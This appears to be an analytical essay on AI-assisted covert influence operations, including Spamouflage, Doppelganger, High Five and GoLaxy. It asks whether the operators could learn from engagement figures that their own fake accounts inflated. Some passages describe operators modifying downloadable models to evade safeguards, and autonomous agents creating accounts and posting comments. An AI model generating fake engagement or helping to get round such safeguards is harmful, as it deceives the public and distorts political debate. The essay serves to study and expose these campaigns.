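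Posting one video under several captions is also how a marketer might test captions. OpenAI does not report that the company used the channels this way, and it may have had another reason, such as making the channels look independent. If the company did compare captions, the number of comments would have depended heavily on which videos it sent its own commenters to. View counts might have been more useful, but they ranged from under 100 to over 1 million per video, and OpenAI advises caution with all the figures because so many comments were inauthentic.

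High Five also commented on mainstream outlets' news reports on Facebook. In its prompts, the operation described its aim as inundating comment sections. It generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN News post, but these made up at most a few percent of the roughly 23,000 comments the post received. Most of the comments that OpenAI found on either platform drew no replies, likes or shares, and none drew more than single-digit numbers of them.

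The same kind of comment could dominate a thread on one of the company's own channels but be lost among the others in a busy thread elsewhere. Most participants in the busy thread may have been real, but they were responding to the news, so the thread's size didn't measure High Five's influence. OpenAI put the operation in Category Two.

OpenAI gave the same rating to Nine-emdash Line, an operation from China whose nickname combines the dashes in its AI-generated text with the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims in the South China Sea. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), an update with the same title as the June report, describes posts that criticised Vietnam, the Philippine president and Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Most got little or no engagement. When posts on X or Instagram did get replies or reposts, these often came only from accounts the operators controlled.

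In one thread, an account attacked two Hong Kong activists, and another account in the network replied that the activists had the courage to speak the truth. OpenAI calls this unusual and does not explain it. The operators may have wanted to stage a debate, or somebody may have made a mistake. Bad Grammar had earlier posted conflicting comments under the same Telegram post. OpenAI thought this might be a way to attract particular audiences or promote division.

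Staged disagreement could mislead a campaign that learns from the content of replies instead of counting them. A language model's summary of the replies would list a defence of the activists as a reaction to the attack. The campaign might then soften or drop the message, even though the only person who objected was invented.

### A campaign spread across several countries

The Trolling Stone operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police arrested in Argentina. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) traces parts of the operation to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably to Argentina and Kazakhstan. Its members ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They used some ChatGPT accounts to generate articles for these pages and others to generate comments about the articles, then posted the comments from a range of social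 media accounts. Most of the comments the operation posted on social media were replies to its own articles.

The Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten engagements. With so few engagements, two or three comments from colleagues could make an article look like the most popular one.

A central list of accounts would have solved this problem, but Trolling Stone may not have had one. Different ChatGPT accounts sometimes generated the comments under a single post, and OpenAI connected the Pakistani part of the operation to a for-hire actor. One set of instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A contractor can meet output targets like these without any real person responding.

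The main exception to the self-replies was a campaign against the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". The operation's accounts complained about this under the magazine's posts about music. One comment got the reply "eh????", apparently from a confused reader, which would have made the comment look more successful if success were measured by the number of replies.

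Despite its tiny engagement, Trolling Stone reached the low end of Category Four because regional news outlets in Argentina seem to have published some of its articles. OpenAI could not confirm how the operation had submitted them. If the operators judged their work by Facebook engagement, they would have overlooked their biggest success. OpenAI saw a similar difference among the Russian and Iranian campaigns it exposed in October 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), those that placed stories in established media appeared to have reached wider audiences than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

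### Amplifiers that did not use ChatGPT

In the cases described so far, OpenAI mostly identified fake replies by their text. It could not do this for Tech and Tariffs, a campaign of likely Chinese origin that criticised American technology policy in comments and cartoons on X. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a second cluster of X accounts that repeatedly reposted and interacted with the campaign's accounts. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. Their own theme was a false story that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

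OpenAI connected the clusters through their behaviour. Accounts from the second cluster reposted a text that a Tech and Tariffs user had generated. Another time, accounts from both clusters quoted the same tweet by an unrelated verified user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the tweet, and all of them looked inauthentic. They dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. X appears to have independently suspended them all.

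This is good circumstantial evidence, but weaker than a text match. The accounts could belong to one team, to two teams with the same employer, or to a supplier that works for several clients. If a separate team reposted the content, the people who wrote it could have mistaken the reposts for outside interest. However, most of the posts got little or no observable engagement, and OpenAI rated the campaign Category One, so there was little engagement to misread.

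The table summarises the cases.

| Operation | Who responded | Reported numbers | How OpenAI linked the responding accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Zeno | Its own accounts | Little or no other engagement | Matching text |
| Spamouflage (Cai Xia thread) | Its own accounts | Ten replies, all its own | Matching text |
| Doppelganger (9GAG) | Its own accounts, then real users who called them bots | 5–10 upvotes and 15–200 downvotes per typical post | Similar creation dates and no other activity |
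| Corrupt Comment | Nobody | No replies, mostly no followers | No responding accounts to link |
| Sneer Review | Mostly its own accounts in the comments; unknown for likes | 199 comments on one video, 25,000 likes on two | Matching text |
| High Five | Dozens of its own accounts on TikTok; unknown for views | Under 100 to over 1 million views per video | Matching text |
| Nine-emdash Line | Often only its own accounts | Little or no engagement on most posts | Matching text |
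| Trolling Stone | Largely its own accounts | Under ten engagements per typical Facebook post | Matching text |
| Tech and Tariffs | A second cluster of inauthentic accounts | Little or no engagement on most posts | Reposts, timing and account histories |

### What text matching misses

Matching replies to text in OpenAI's records gives only a minimum count of the fake ones. If OpenAI finds 12 of a post's 20 replies in its records, at least 12 are fake, but the other 8 could be real, or the operators could have written them by hand or with another company's model.

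AI developers could be missing much of a campaign's text. AI-generated text seems to have made up only a minority of Spamouflage's output in 2024, and many of its accounts alternated between ChatGPT's comments and clumsier ones apparently written by people. By October 2025, OpenAI was seeing more operators who appeared to use several AI models. The Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described in February 2026 relied partly on models that the operators ran themselves, where no developer could see the text.

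Likes and views contain no text to match. OpenAI can point to suspicious ratios, such as Doppelganger's 1,000 shares without a like, but it cannot list the accounts that liked Sneer Review's videos. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 post that it does not always know how people distribute content from its products. It can also lose sight of an operation by banning its accounts. After OpenAI banned Nine-emdash Line's ChatGPT accounts, the network kept posting on X, where the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently discovered part of it.

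OpenAI's reports are also a selective sample, because the company can report only operations that it caught using its models. An operation that writes both its posts and its replies with ChatGPT leaves more evidence than one that writes only posts, so self-replying campaigns are probably overrepresented. But if an operation wrote its posts with ChatGPT and its replies with a model on its own computers, OpenAI might mistake the replies for public interest. The reports show that self-replies recur in operations from several countries, but they cannot show what share of all influence operations use them.

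OpenAI also has interests in what it reports. A finding that people misused its models to little effect suits the company better than a finding that the misuse worked, and Tech and Tariffs belonged to a network that was attacking OpenAI. The news site CyberScoop notes in *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate on data centers* that the company is not a neutral party on data centres, the subject of the other campaign in the June 2026 report. These interests don't make the text matches wrong, but outsiders cannot fully check the matches because OpenAI does not publish the underlying ChatGPT records. They can check some of the public activity, as Philstar.com did.

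### Did anyone learn from the numbers?

None of these cases shows a campaign changing its messages because of fake engagement. To establish that, an investigator would need to see the operators read an engagement count that included fake activity, draw a conclusion from it and act on it. OpenAI's reports mostly show an earlier stage, when the operators produce the posts and replies.

Some operations showed a little interest in audiences. Spamouflage used ChatGPT to summarise large numbers of social media posts and analyse their sentiment. High Five asked it to analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. Uncle Spam, a Chinese operation that argued both sides of American political debates, asked which posting times would attract the most engagement, and Nine-emdash Line asked how to start a TikTok challenge. Most of these requests were for research into other people's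 conversations or general marketing advice, which a model can provide without data on how the operation's own posts have performed.

Two cases from 2026 come closer. The operators of the Data Center Bandwagon campaign uploaded to ChatGPT a work report that proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a user who had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. But the work report was a plan, and OpenAI does not say whether the summaries covered readers' reactions or just the channels' own posts.

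The evidence may be missing partly because of where OpenAI can look. An operator who keeps engagement figures in a spreadsheet and discusses them in a meeting leaves no record of them in ChatGPT. A simpler possible explanation is that many of these operations were not trying to learn much. If a campaign's job is to post 20 times a day per account, its strategy doesn't depend on replies, so fake replies cannot distort it.

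### Analysts read the same numbers

Fake signs of success have also misled OpenAI's analysts. In October 2024, they placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation had exploited technical flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. In October 2025, OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

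Follower counts can also mislead. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes an X account with 17,000 followers that belonged to VAGue Focus, an operation that posed as a news outlet and a consultancy. The account was created in 2014 under a different name, tweeted for three days, and then stayed silent until mid-2024, a pattern typical of accounts that an operation has taken over. Its followers may have been real people who had followed it under its earlier name a decade before. Some of Uncle Spam's accounts had thousands of followers, but OpenAI could not assess whether those followers were authentic, and most of the operation's posts still got few or no likes.

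OpenAI does not always discuss this problem. The Russian campaign with the Telegram channels promoted a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, and its social media posts typically got few views. OpenAI still placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, with "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". The clearest indication OpenAI gives is that the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but it does not say how many were real.

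The operator already knows which accounts it runs and what it bought, but an analyst also has to use matching text, odd ratios and account histories to infer this. Neither the operator nor the analyst can see which of the remaining likes and views came from real people. The platform has much better data on that, including the logins and devices behind each account.

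## What platforms and journalists found in campaigns run by AI agents

Meta can often tell a network's own accounts from its audience, but it publishes little of that detail. For most of the networks it takes down, it reports how many accounts it removed, how many accounts followed them and how much the operators spent on ads, but not how many of the followers were real people.

Outsiders can still use these figures to correct their guesses. OpenAI's clearest sign that the operation behind the fake International Burke Institute had a real audience was its Telegram following. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) says the same operation spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads, but only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts. These low counts don't prove the Telegram followers were fake, but they are a reason for doubt.

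Meta could also check whether a network's posts drifted towards whatever had recently drawn likes, as they should if its agents were learning from likes. Meta's case studies do not report such a test, so the evidence has to come from its descriptions of how networks behaved. A change in behaviour is not enough to show learning, because takedowns, elections and new instructions from a client can also change what a network posts.

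### Comments on the network's own posts

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) described influence operators using AI to create fake news personas and write tailored articles. The company judged that AI made operators more efficient but that Meta's defences remained robust. Its two 2026 reports focus more on networks that also create fake audiences.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) describes an Iranian network that posed mainly as Americans. A core of "creator" accounts, including a supposed political scientist and a women's rights activist, produced the posts. A larger ring of "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on them. Meta reported that engagement from authentic communities was negligible.

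Yet about 41,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram. The network's own 302 accounts could make up less than 1% of these followers. The rest could have been bought followers, unrelated bots or real people who never engaged, and Meta does not say which. A program that learned from follower counts would have rated the network a success, though Meta says it was not.

The August report describes three more networks that boosted their own posts.

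| Network | Accounts removed, excluding Pages and groups | Followers on Instagram | Followers of Facebook Pages | What Meta reports about authentic engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, targeting the US (March) | 302 | 41,000 | 15 | Negligible |
| Israel, for hire, targeting eight countries (August) | 1,259 | 248,000 | 32,500 | No figure |
| Iran, targeting five African countries (August) | 34 | 4,200 | 12,800 | No figure |
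| Iran, mainly targeting Azerbaijan (August) | 111 | 77,200 | 23,600 | No figure |

The Israeli network was the most automated of the four. It ran pages that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists, and connected a large group of simpler accounts to a commercial AI model. These accounts commented on the main pages' posts to increase their reach. The operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta doesn't report whether the comments increased reach. If they did, even the real likes would have been a poor guide to a post's appeal, as with the farmer's boosted post.

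The model wrote comments that suited each post. A program can do this by reading the post, without recording how its earlier comments did or learning from them. Meta concludes that AI now forms part of systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content" with little human work per item. In the Israeli case, Meta describes the system adapting its messages to the post and the target country, but not changing them because of how people responded.

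A network that Meta attributes to the Pakistani military's media wing also posted comments that appeared to be AI-generated, both on its own posts and on other people's, and it used AI tools to identify targets. Comments on other people's posts at least give real people a chance to answer, but Meta doesn't say whether anyone did.

### Doppelganger's "memes to nowhere"

Doppelganger, the Russian operation whose fake replies annoyed users of 9GAG, has also tried to advertise on Meta's platforms. Since late 2024, its typical ad has been what Meta calls a "meme to nowhere", an image with a short text overlay and no link to any website. Meta says the campaign builds no audience and that automated systems block the ads quickly, typically before anyone sees them. Meta gives no view, like or comment counts for the ads, but if its account is accurate, almost nobody engaged with them.

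An ordinary advertiser gets better feedback than someone who posts through fake accounts, because the platform reports how many people saw each ad and how many clicked on it. Doppelganger's operators lose much of this advantage because their ads contain no links, so they can't bring visitors to a website, and blocked ads get no views. The operators can still learn whether an ad got past Meta's filters, but they can't infer public opinion in Germany or France from that.

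Operators do seem to react to enforcement. After Meta removed the Iranian network with the creators and amplifiers, the people behind it came back with an approach that took less effort. Their new accounts had barely developed personas and mostly posted comments, with almost no original posts. Another network, run from France and Spain and probably working for Russian clients, tried to avoid Meta's rules on political advertising. It ran patriotic but non-political ads to attract a real audience, then put political content into its ordinary posts.

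A takedown is in some ways better feedback for a campaign than a like, because it is hard to miss and an unrelated spam bot is unlikely to cause one. But it only shows what the platform detects. A campaign that learned only from takedowns would get better at surviving but not at persuading people, and might become less persuasive. Meta says the quality of the Iranian operators' content fell after the takedown.

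Doppelganger's changes of target do not suggest that it was learning from an audience either. The ads stopped in late January 2026, resumed in March with a focus on Hungary before its election, and returned to France and Germany in late May, but not to Israel. The election explains the Hungarian ads. Meta doesn't explain the pause or the decision to drop Israel. Meta sells the advertising and has an interest in reporting that its filters work, so its statement that people rarely saw the ads deserves some caution.

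### An operation that ran its own polls

The closest thing to a learning loop in Meta's August report is one network's use of opinion polls. Meta attributes the network to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation founded by the Moscow city government, and says ANO Dialog coordinated the campaign with a Russian PR firm. The network targeted Moldova, Ukraine, the United States and several African countries. In the United States, it placed favourable articles about the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev on news sites that publish for payment. At the same time, it distributed surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively.

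This operation tried to measure opinion itself, but its polls would have been hard to learn from. Meta says that the network's surveys often used emotionally charged, leading questions, and that the network then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. Questions written to produce an impressive number give a biased measure of what people think, even if there is no fake engagement and every respondent belongs to the target audience.

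If the survey runs alongside the articles, the operators need an earlier poll or a comparison group that did not see the articles to know whether the articles changed anyone's mind. Meta doesn't say whether the operators had either, or whether the results changed what they published. People also seem to have done the polling, and there is no sign that an AI agent read the answers.

### A language-model network on X in 2024

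In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University documented an early network of at least 686 automated accounts on X that used language models to join political conversations. The accounts had made over 130,000 posts, all of them replies to other users. They mostly supported Donald Trump and other Republicans, but also replied to posts about sport, probably as camouflage. They had an average of 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, so replying under popular posts was an easy way to get at least some views.

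By mid-September 2024 the network had received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or about one like or repost for every 23 posts. A typical post got several dozen views.

This may have been enough data for some crude learning. If the average post got 40 views, the network would have had about 5.2 million views, and 0.06% of them would have led to a like. By the usual statistical standard, distinguishing a message with that like rate from one with twice the rate would take about 39,000 views per message, or roughly 1,000 posts. On several days that summer, the network made more than 1,000 posts about the presidential race alone. The calculation is generous because it assumes that all views and likes came from people and ignores differences between the threads in which the replies appeared. Still, the network would have had enough posts to compare a few broad themes.

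There is little sign that the network tried to learn from engagement. Its accounts did not reply to users who answered them. Some posts accidentally included parts of the instructions to the language model, and the examples Linvill and Warren quote cover political stance, hashtags, length and topics to avoid. The main changes they found have other explanations. Output rose shortly before the June debate between Trump and Joe Biden, and attacks on particular candidates came and went with the primaries. In June the network also switched from an OpenAI model to Dolphin, which has fewer restrictions on what it will write.

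Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs, which people see as they pass by. If the network's purpose was to make support for a candidate look more common than it was, it could keep posting without measuring engagement, just as people put up yard signs without tracking how drivers respond.

The accounts were probably talking mostly to real people. Linvill told Axios, in *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), that bots were a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics. If he was right, third-party bots would have been a minor problem for a program that learned from written replies in 2024. Follower counts seem to have been less reliable, because the network had fake followers of its own.

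### Agents that opened their own accounts

The campaigns described in a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz were more automated. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the groups behind them modified downloadable Chinese models so that the agents would evade safeguards against manipulation. The agents filled fake profiles on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok with false information about politics and current events. US officials called this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an online influence campaign. The officials and outside experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

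The officials' examples of these stages are creating accounts, coordinating messages and framing them. An agent can do all of that before anyone responds, so these examples are good evidence of automated production but not of automated learning. They are also hard to check because the newspaper relied on anonymous US officials and security researchers, according to *Çin, İran ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla sosyal medyada etki kampanyaları yürüttüğü iddia edildi* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

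IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the *Times* that the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. Meta's discovery of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan suggests that there are plenty of accounts to buy or store, but IntelEye's experience shows that buyers may not be able to use the ones they get.

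The investigation found that IntelEye's accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. Sellek said the company does not run influence campaigns and the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides is consistent with that explanation, since a test may not need a political aim, but it is also consistent with an attempt to inflame the debate.

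The agents left comments on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful. Each comment adds to a post's comment count, so he presumably meant that they failed to attract much further engagement. His remark implies that somebody looked at the results, which most of these cases don't show. But nothing indicates that the agents themselves read the results and changed their comments. Sellek also has a reason to play down the effect of a project he describes as research, whereas a company selling influence would have a reason to exaggerate it.

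Meta did not name the company behind the "Mother-Child" network. The network also came from Israel and used automated comments, and it had 1,044 Instagram accounts, but these similarities are not enough to identify it with IntelEye.

### How common are such agents?

A month before the *Times* published its investigation, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic capabilities "extensively at scale". The two findings are compatible, because hundreds of agents running thousands of accounts may be new but not large by Meta's standards. The company removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages in a single gift-card fraud case. Its report also covers only its own platforms, and mainly the first half of 2026.

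Meta defines agentic models as systems that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and adapt to feedback on their own. The *Times* investigation offers much stronger evidence of agents carrying out tasks than of agents adapting to feedback.

*More sophistication less slop*, by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, reaches a similar conclusion about X. The company found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and that operators were not widely using AI agents to create accounts. It thinks they are probably using AI to improve their content instead. By contrast, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the social media analysis company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of campaigns' production. Both findings can be right, because Two Six tracked Russian and Chinese accounts on one platform, while Graphika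 studied campaigns that use AI.

A large number of accounts can also make a campaign look bigger than it is. In 2026, X said it had found a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American data centres. X gave no figures for the reach of those posts and didn't say what the rest of the accounts were doing. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He concluded that no real people had seen the posts about data centres. That may be slightly too strong, since people can see a post without reacting to it and he searched for only one hashtag, but it is a better estimate of reach than the number of accounts in the bot farm.

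Linvill connected the posts to Data Center Bandwagon, the operation that had proposed repeated tests on Facebook in a work report. The accounts he found on X would have been of little use for such tests, because X suspended each one after two or three posts and there were no responses to compare.

X's announcement, however, got 3.2 million views. If the operators judged their work by how often people mentioned it, their best result may have come months after their accounts stopped posting.

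## How operators report success to their own superiors

OpenAI thinks the people behind Data Center Bandwagon belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They used ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports. Such reports can show which numbers a campaign collects and how it uses them, which its public posts rarely do. However, the people who write them usually want money or approval from the people who read them.

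### Testing messages while staging the response

The work report that proposed repeated tests on Facebook also recommended that the operation's accounts interact with one another in ways that looked organic. These two practices conflict if the tests count the accounts' own interactions. Suppose the team tests a comic strip about electricity bills against a photograph with a caption, and its own accounts comment on the comic strip because that is the day's priority. The comic strip gets more comments, so the team makes more comic strips, and its accounts comment on those too.

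The team could avoid this conflict by leaving its own accounts out of the count. It may have had the records to do so, since it used ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets. OpenAI does not say whose usernames they were. The Facebook report also included a plan to use ads, which have separate figures for views and clicks. A few dozen commenting accounts would hardly affect those figures, so tests on ads could have worked even if the comments on ordinary posts were misleading. There is no evidence that the team ran any of these tests.

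### Status reports on a campaign against Japan's prime minister

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations".

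According to OpenAI, the status report covered five lines of attack, claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support, and listed hashtags it had launched. One hashtag called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found very little. The most popular YouTube video had four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no engagement, though the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views. The user estimated that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI may have missed posts that did better, although accounts removed that quickly have little time to find an audience.

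These parts of the report describe the unit's work, but a superior could not learn from them whether anyone in Japan had seen the posts. In November the accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. The operators can hardly have learned this from engagement, since the posts had so few views. More likely, somebody who knew Japanese corrected the phrase.

The unit did disclose some failures, though. The user recorded the removed accounts, and according to another update, fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms got more than 300 shares or comments. That is less than 0.3%, and a unit trying to impress its superiors would be unlikely to invent such a low figure. Even the 150 may overstate public interest. The wider operations used thousands of accounts, a few hundred of which could push a post past 300 shares on their own, and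 OpenAI does not say who shared the posts.

The unit had better feedback on its harassment of dissidents. It claimed that it had filed thousands of reports against one of them, Hui Bo, and that X had restricted his account as a result. OpenAI found in late November 2025 that the account was restricted. X may have had other reasons, but the operators could observe the restriction, and fake likes could not have produced it. If the unit learned from results like this, it would have had reason to shift effort from persuading the public to silencing critics.

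### What the Social Design Agency counted

The Social Design Agency is the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, and its main client is the Russian presidential administration. In 2024, journalists obtained thousands of its internal files. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, judged the files authentic because the metadata was mostly intact and the names, places and dates matched earlier investigations. This is evidence that the agency wrote the files, but not that the numbers in them are accurate.

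*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a report in which the agency claimed that its bots had produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The agency's records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator", so if the number is real, software must have posted almost all of the comments. The report also claimed 39,899 other pieces of content, including 4,641 videos. These figures count output and don't measure how many people read or watched it.

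The agency did have data on its audience. The files include 480 screenshots from Facebook's Ads Manager, which shows advertisers how their ads perform. Between May and July 2022, these ads appeared on screens at least 15.2 million times, drew at least 74,000 clicks and cost at least $48,000. One ad in Italy reached 71,677 users and got 222 clicks, a rate of 0.31%, while the average was 0.57%. By the usual textbook standard, detecting a difference of that size takes about 10,000 viewers per ad, so the agency had more than enough data to tell which ads drew more clicks.

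The meeting notes that Bouchaud and colleagues quote address a cruder question, which ads Meta would accept. In June 2024 a staff member reported that political ads had become impossible in Germany but that "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. Other content still worked, and cat videos were doing well. The staff thought Facebook had banned political ads, but Bouchaud and colleagues know of no such ban in these countries, so the staff were apparently wrong about why Meta was rejecting their ads. A program that learned only from acceptances could have switched from political ads to cat videos.

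The agency also used its opponents' work to measure its success. One document cited Meta's count of posts with misinformation in the first half of 2023, which included 7.4 million in France and 6.8 million in Germany. Meta's figures did not show how many of these posts came from the agency, so the agency chose one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries, reviewed everything each had published from January to September, and calculated what share concerned its own content. The document concluded that the project had succeeded in France and Germany and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain.

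This method could be wrong by a huge factor because fact-checkers look for claims that seem prominent or harmful instead of picking posts at random. They can also easily find a campaign that researchers already follow closely. If 5% of a French fact-checker's articles concerned the agency, the method would attribute 370,000 French posts to the agency, even if the real number was a few thousand.

The agency was not trying to influence fact-checkers, so their attention contaminates the signal. The document is the clearest case so far of operators drawing a conclusion from a contaminated signal and recommending action based on it. The recommendation was about where to expand, not which message to use, and the agency would presumably have benefited from a larger project.

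Some of its other measures were harder to fake. According to Laine and Morozova, one list of performance indicators for the German project included the far-right party Alternative for Germany reaching 20% in the polls and 55% of Germans being unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for the sake of victory. Fake accounts cannot answer a properly run poll, but a party's popularity depends on much more than one agency's memes. After the 2024 European Parliament elections, the agency pointed to the right's gains and declared its social media campaign "a serious success". In the same document, it warned that these gains might not help Russia, since Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, supported Ukraine.

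Outside researchers doubt the agency's claims of success. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University examined the leaked files and wrote about them in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). In his reading, the agency misled the Kremlin about its success while trying to mislead the West. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 of the documents for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and found that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that the agency exploited Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. The agency's monitoring team would have helped with this, because from September 2023 it collected foreign media references to Doppelganger for a report showcasing the agency's work.

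### Millions of views

A second leak, mostly about 2025, shows similar habits. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe reports on two false stories. An internal document claimed over ten million views for the first, which said the Armenian prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille. The second, which said the Ukrainian president had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai, was credited with over 86 million.

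The Dubai story spread widely, so not everything the agency reported was invented. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* independently puts the story's audience in the millions. But a worldwide total can include views by bots, repeat views by the same person, and views by people who watched the story being debunked. The agency's internal reports acknowledged the fact-checks, so the staff who wrote them knew that some of the attention was hostile.

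Operators also favoured press coverage as a measure of success. The agency was involved in vandalism as well as online campaigns. Its report on an operation that left pig heads outside mosques in and around Paris ended with a long list of news articles. When vandals blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of German cars, apparently to discredit the Green Party, one participant in the leaked chats sent an official a link and wrote that Deutsche Welle was "writing about us". These articles were real, but reports of the damage do not show that any reader blamed the Greens.

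### GoLaxy's claims of live adaptation

The documents described so far contain quotas, tallies and plans for tests, but no automated learning. Documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, seem to go further. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University examined 399 leaked pages, which the university has published in an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to a *New York Times* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy privately claimed that its "Smart Propaganda System" could reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government.

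Goldstein and Benson say that the system's content adapts in real time. Benson, who was initially very sceptical of the files, told the news site The Record, in *The GoLaxy papers*, that the fake personas' adaptability struck him most. This could mean that a persona changes its next sentence in response to what somebody has just written to it, as any chatbot does. It could also mean that the system records which messages worked across thousands of conversations and uses more of those. Only the second would be the learning loop, and the public descriptions do not clearly separate the two.

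It is also unclear how much of the system works. Goldstein and Benson wrote in a guest essay, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), that GoLaxy was already undertaking such operations. Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious in *Outsourcing Influence*, writing that GoLaxy is experimenting with autonomous systems that produce comments, reposts and likes, but that fully autonomous ones still seem to be mostly in testing. Researchers found that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage, and the documents suggest that the company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. GoLaxy denied the claims when the *Times* asked about them.

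Ohlberg's reading seems more plausible because a company that depends on government contracts has good reason to describe a prototype as a finished product. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build, but weaker evidence of its actual capabilities.

If the system works as the researchers describe, it has the same problem as Data Center Bandwagon's Facebook plan, because it would both produce likes and respond to the public's reactions. GoLaxy should be able to recognise its own accounts. But it has also sold software for monitoring public opinion since at least 2009, so a client who bought both products would rely on GoLaxy to measure its own success.

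### Why staff and contractors inflate the numbers

Ohlberg describes a crowded market in China, where many firms compete to sell such services to government agencies, which routinely contract with different vendors. Since 2016, a central government directive has made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to surges of online criticism, and failure can damage officials' careers. Some of the firms' software also tracks the people who write the comments. The main features of one commenting system, from the company Beijing Wisdom Star, are monitoring staff, simplifying tasks and evaluating performance.

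An evaluation like this gives people a reason to inflate the number it uses. Suppose two contractors run the campaign against the trade agreement. One has the farmer, who gets 20 real replies, and the other has the student, who gets 40. If each must report 60 replies to get paid, the first contractor adds 40 fakes and the second adds 20. The client sees 60 replies for each and can't tell which message is better. More data won't help, because both contractors will top up their totals again the next day. There is no particular reason for unrelated spam to favour the weaker message, but contractors add more fakes to it because it has the larger shortfall.

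If the client instead pays for every reply, each contractor adds as many as it can, and the ranking mostly reflects who has more accounts.

Payment by volume does not depend on the audience's response, but it can still distort the feedback, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. The Social Design Agency had volume quotas, such as 400 article comments for one project in France and Germany, and Trolling Stone required 20 posts a day from each account. The operation's own pages are an easy place for staff to post these comments. A comment there counts as output for the person who wrote it and as a response for the person who runs the page.

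A complete list of the fake accounts does not help with an invented total, because someone can type "86 million views" into a report without using any bots. A fully automated campaign that took its counts straight from the platforms would avoid invented totals, but it would still count the contractors' fake replies. The campaigns whose documents have leaked had people at every stage, and even Sneer Review's operators used ChatGPT to write a performance review.

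### Do the managers believe the reports?

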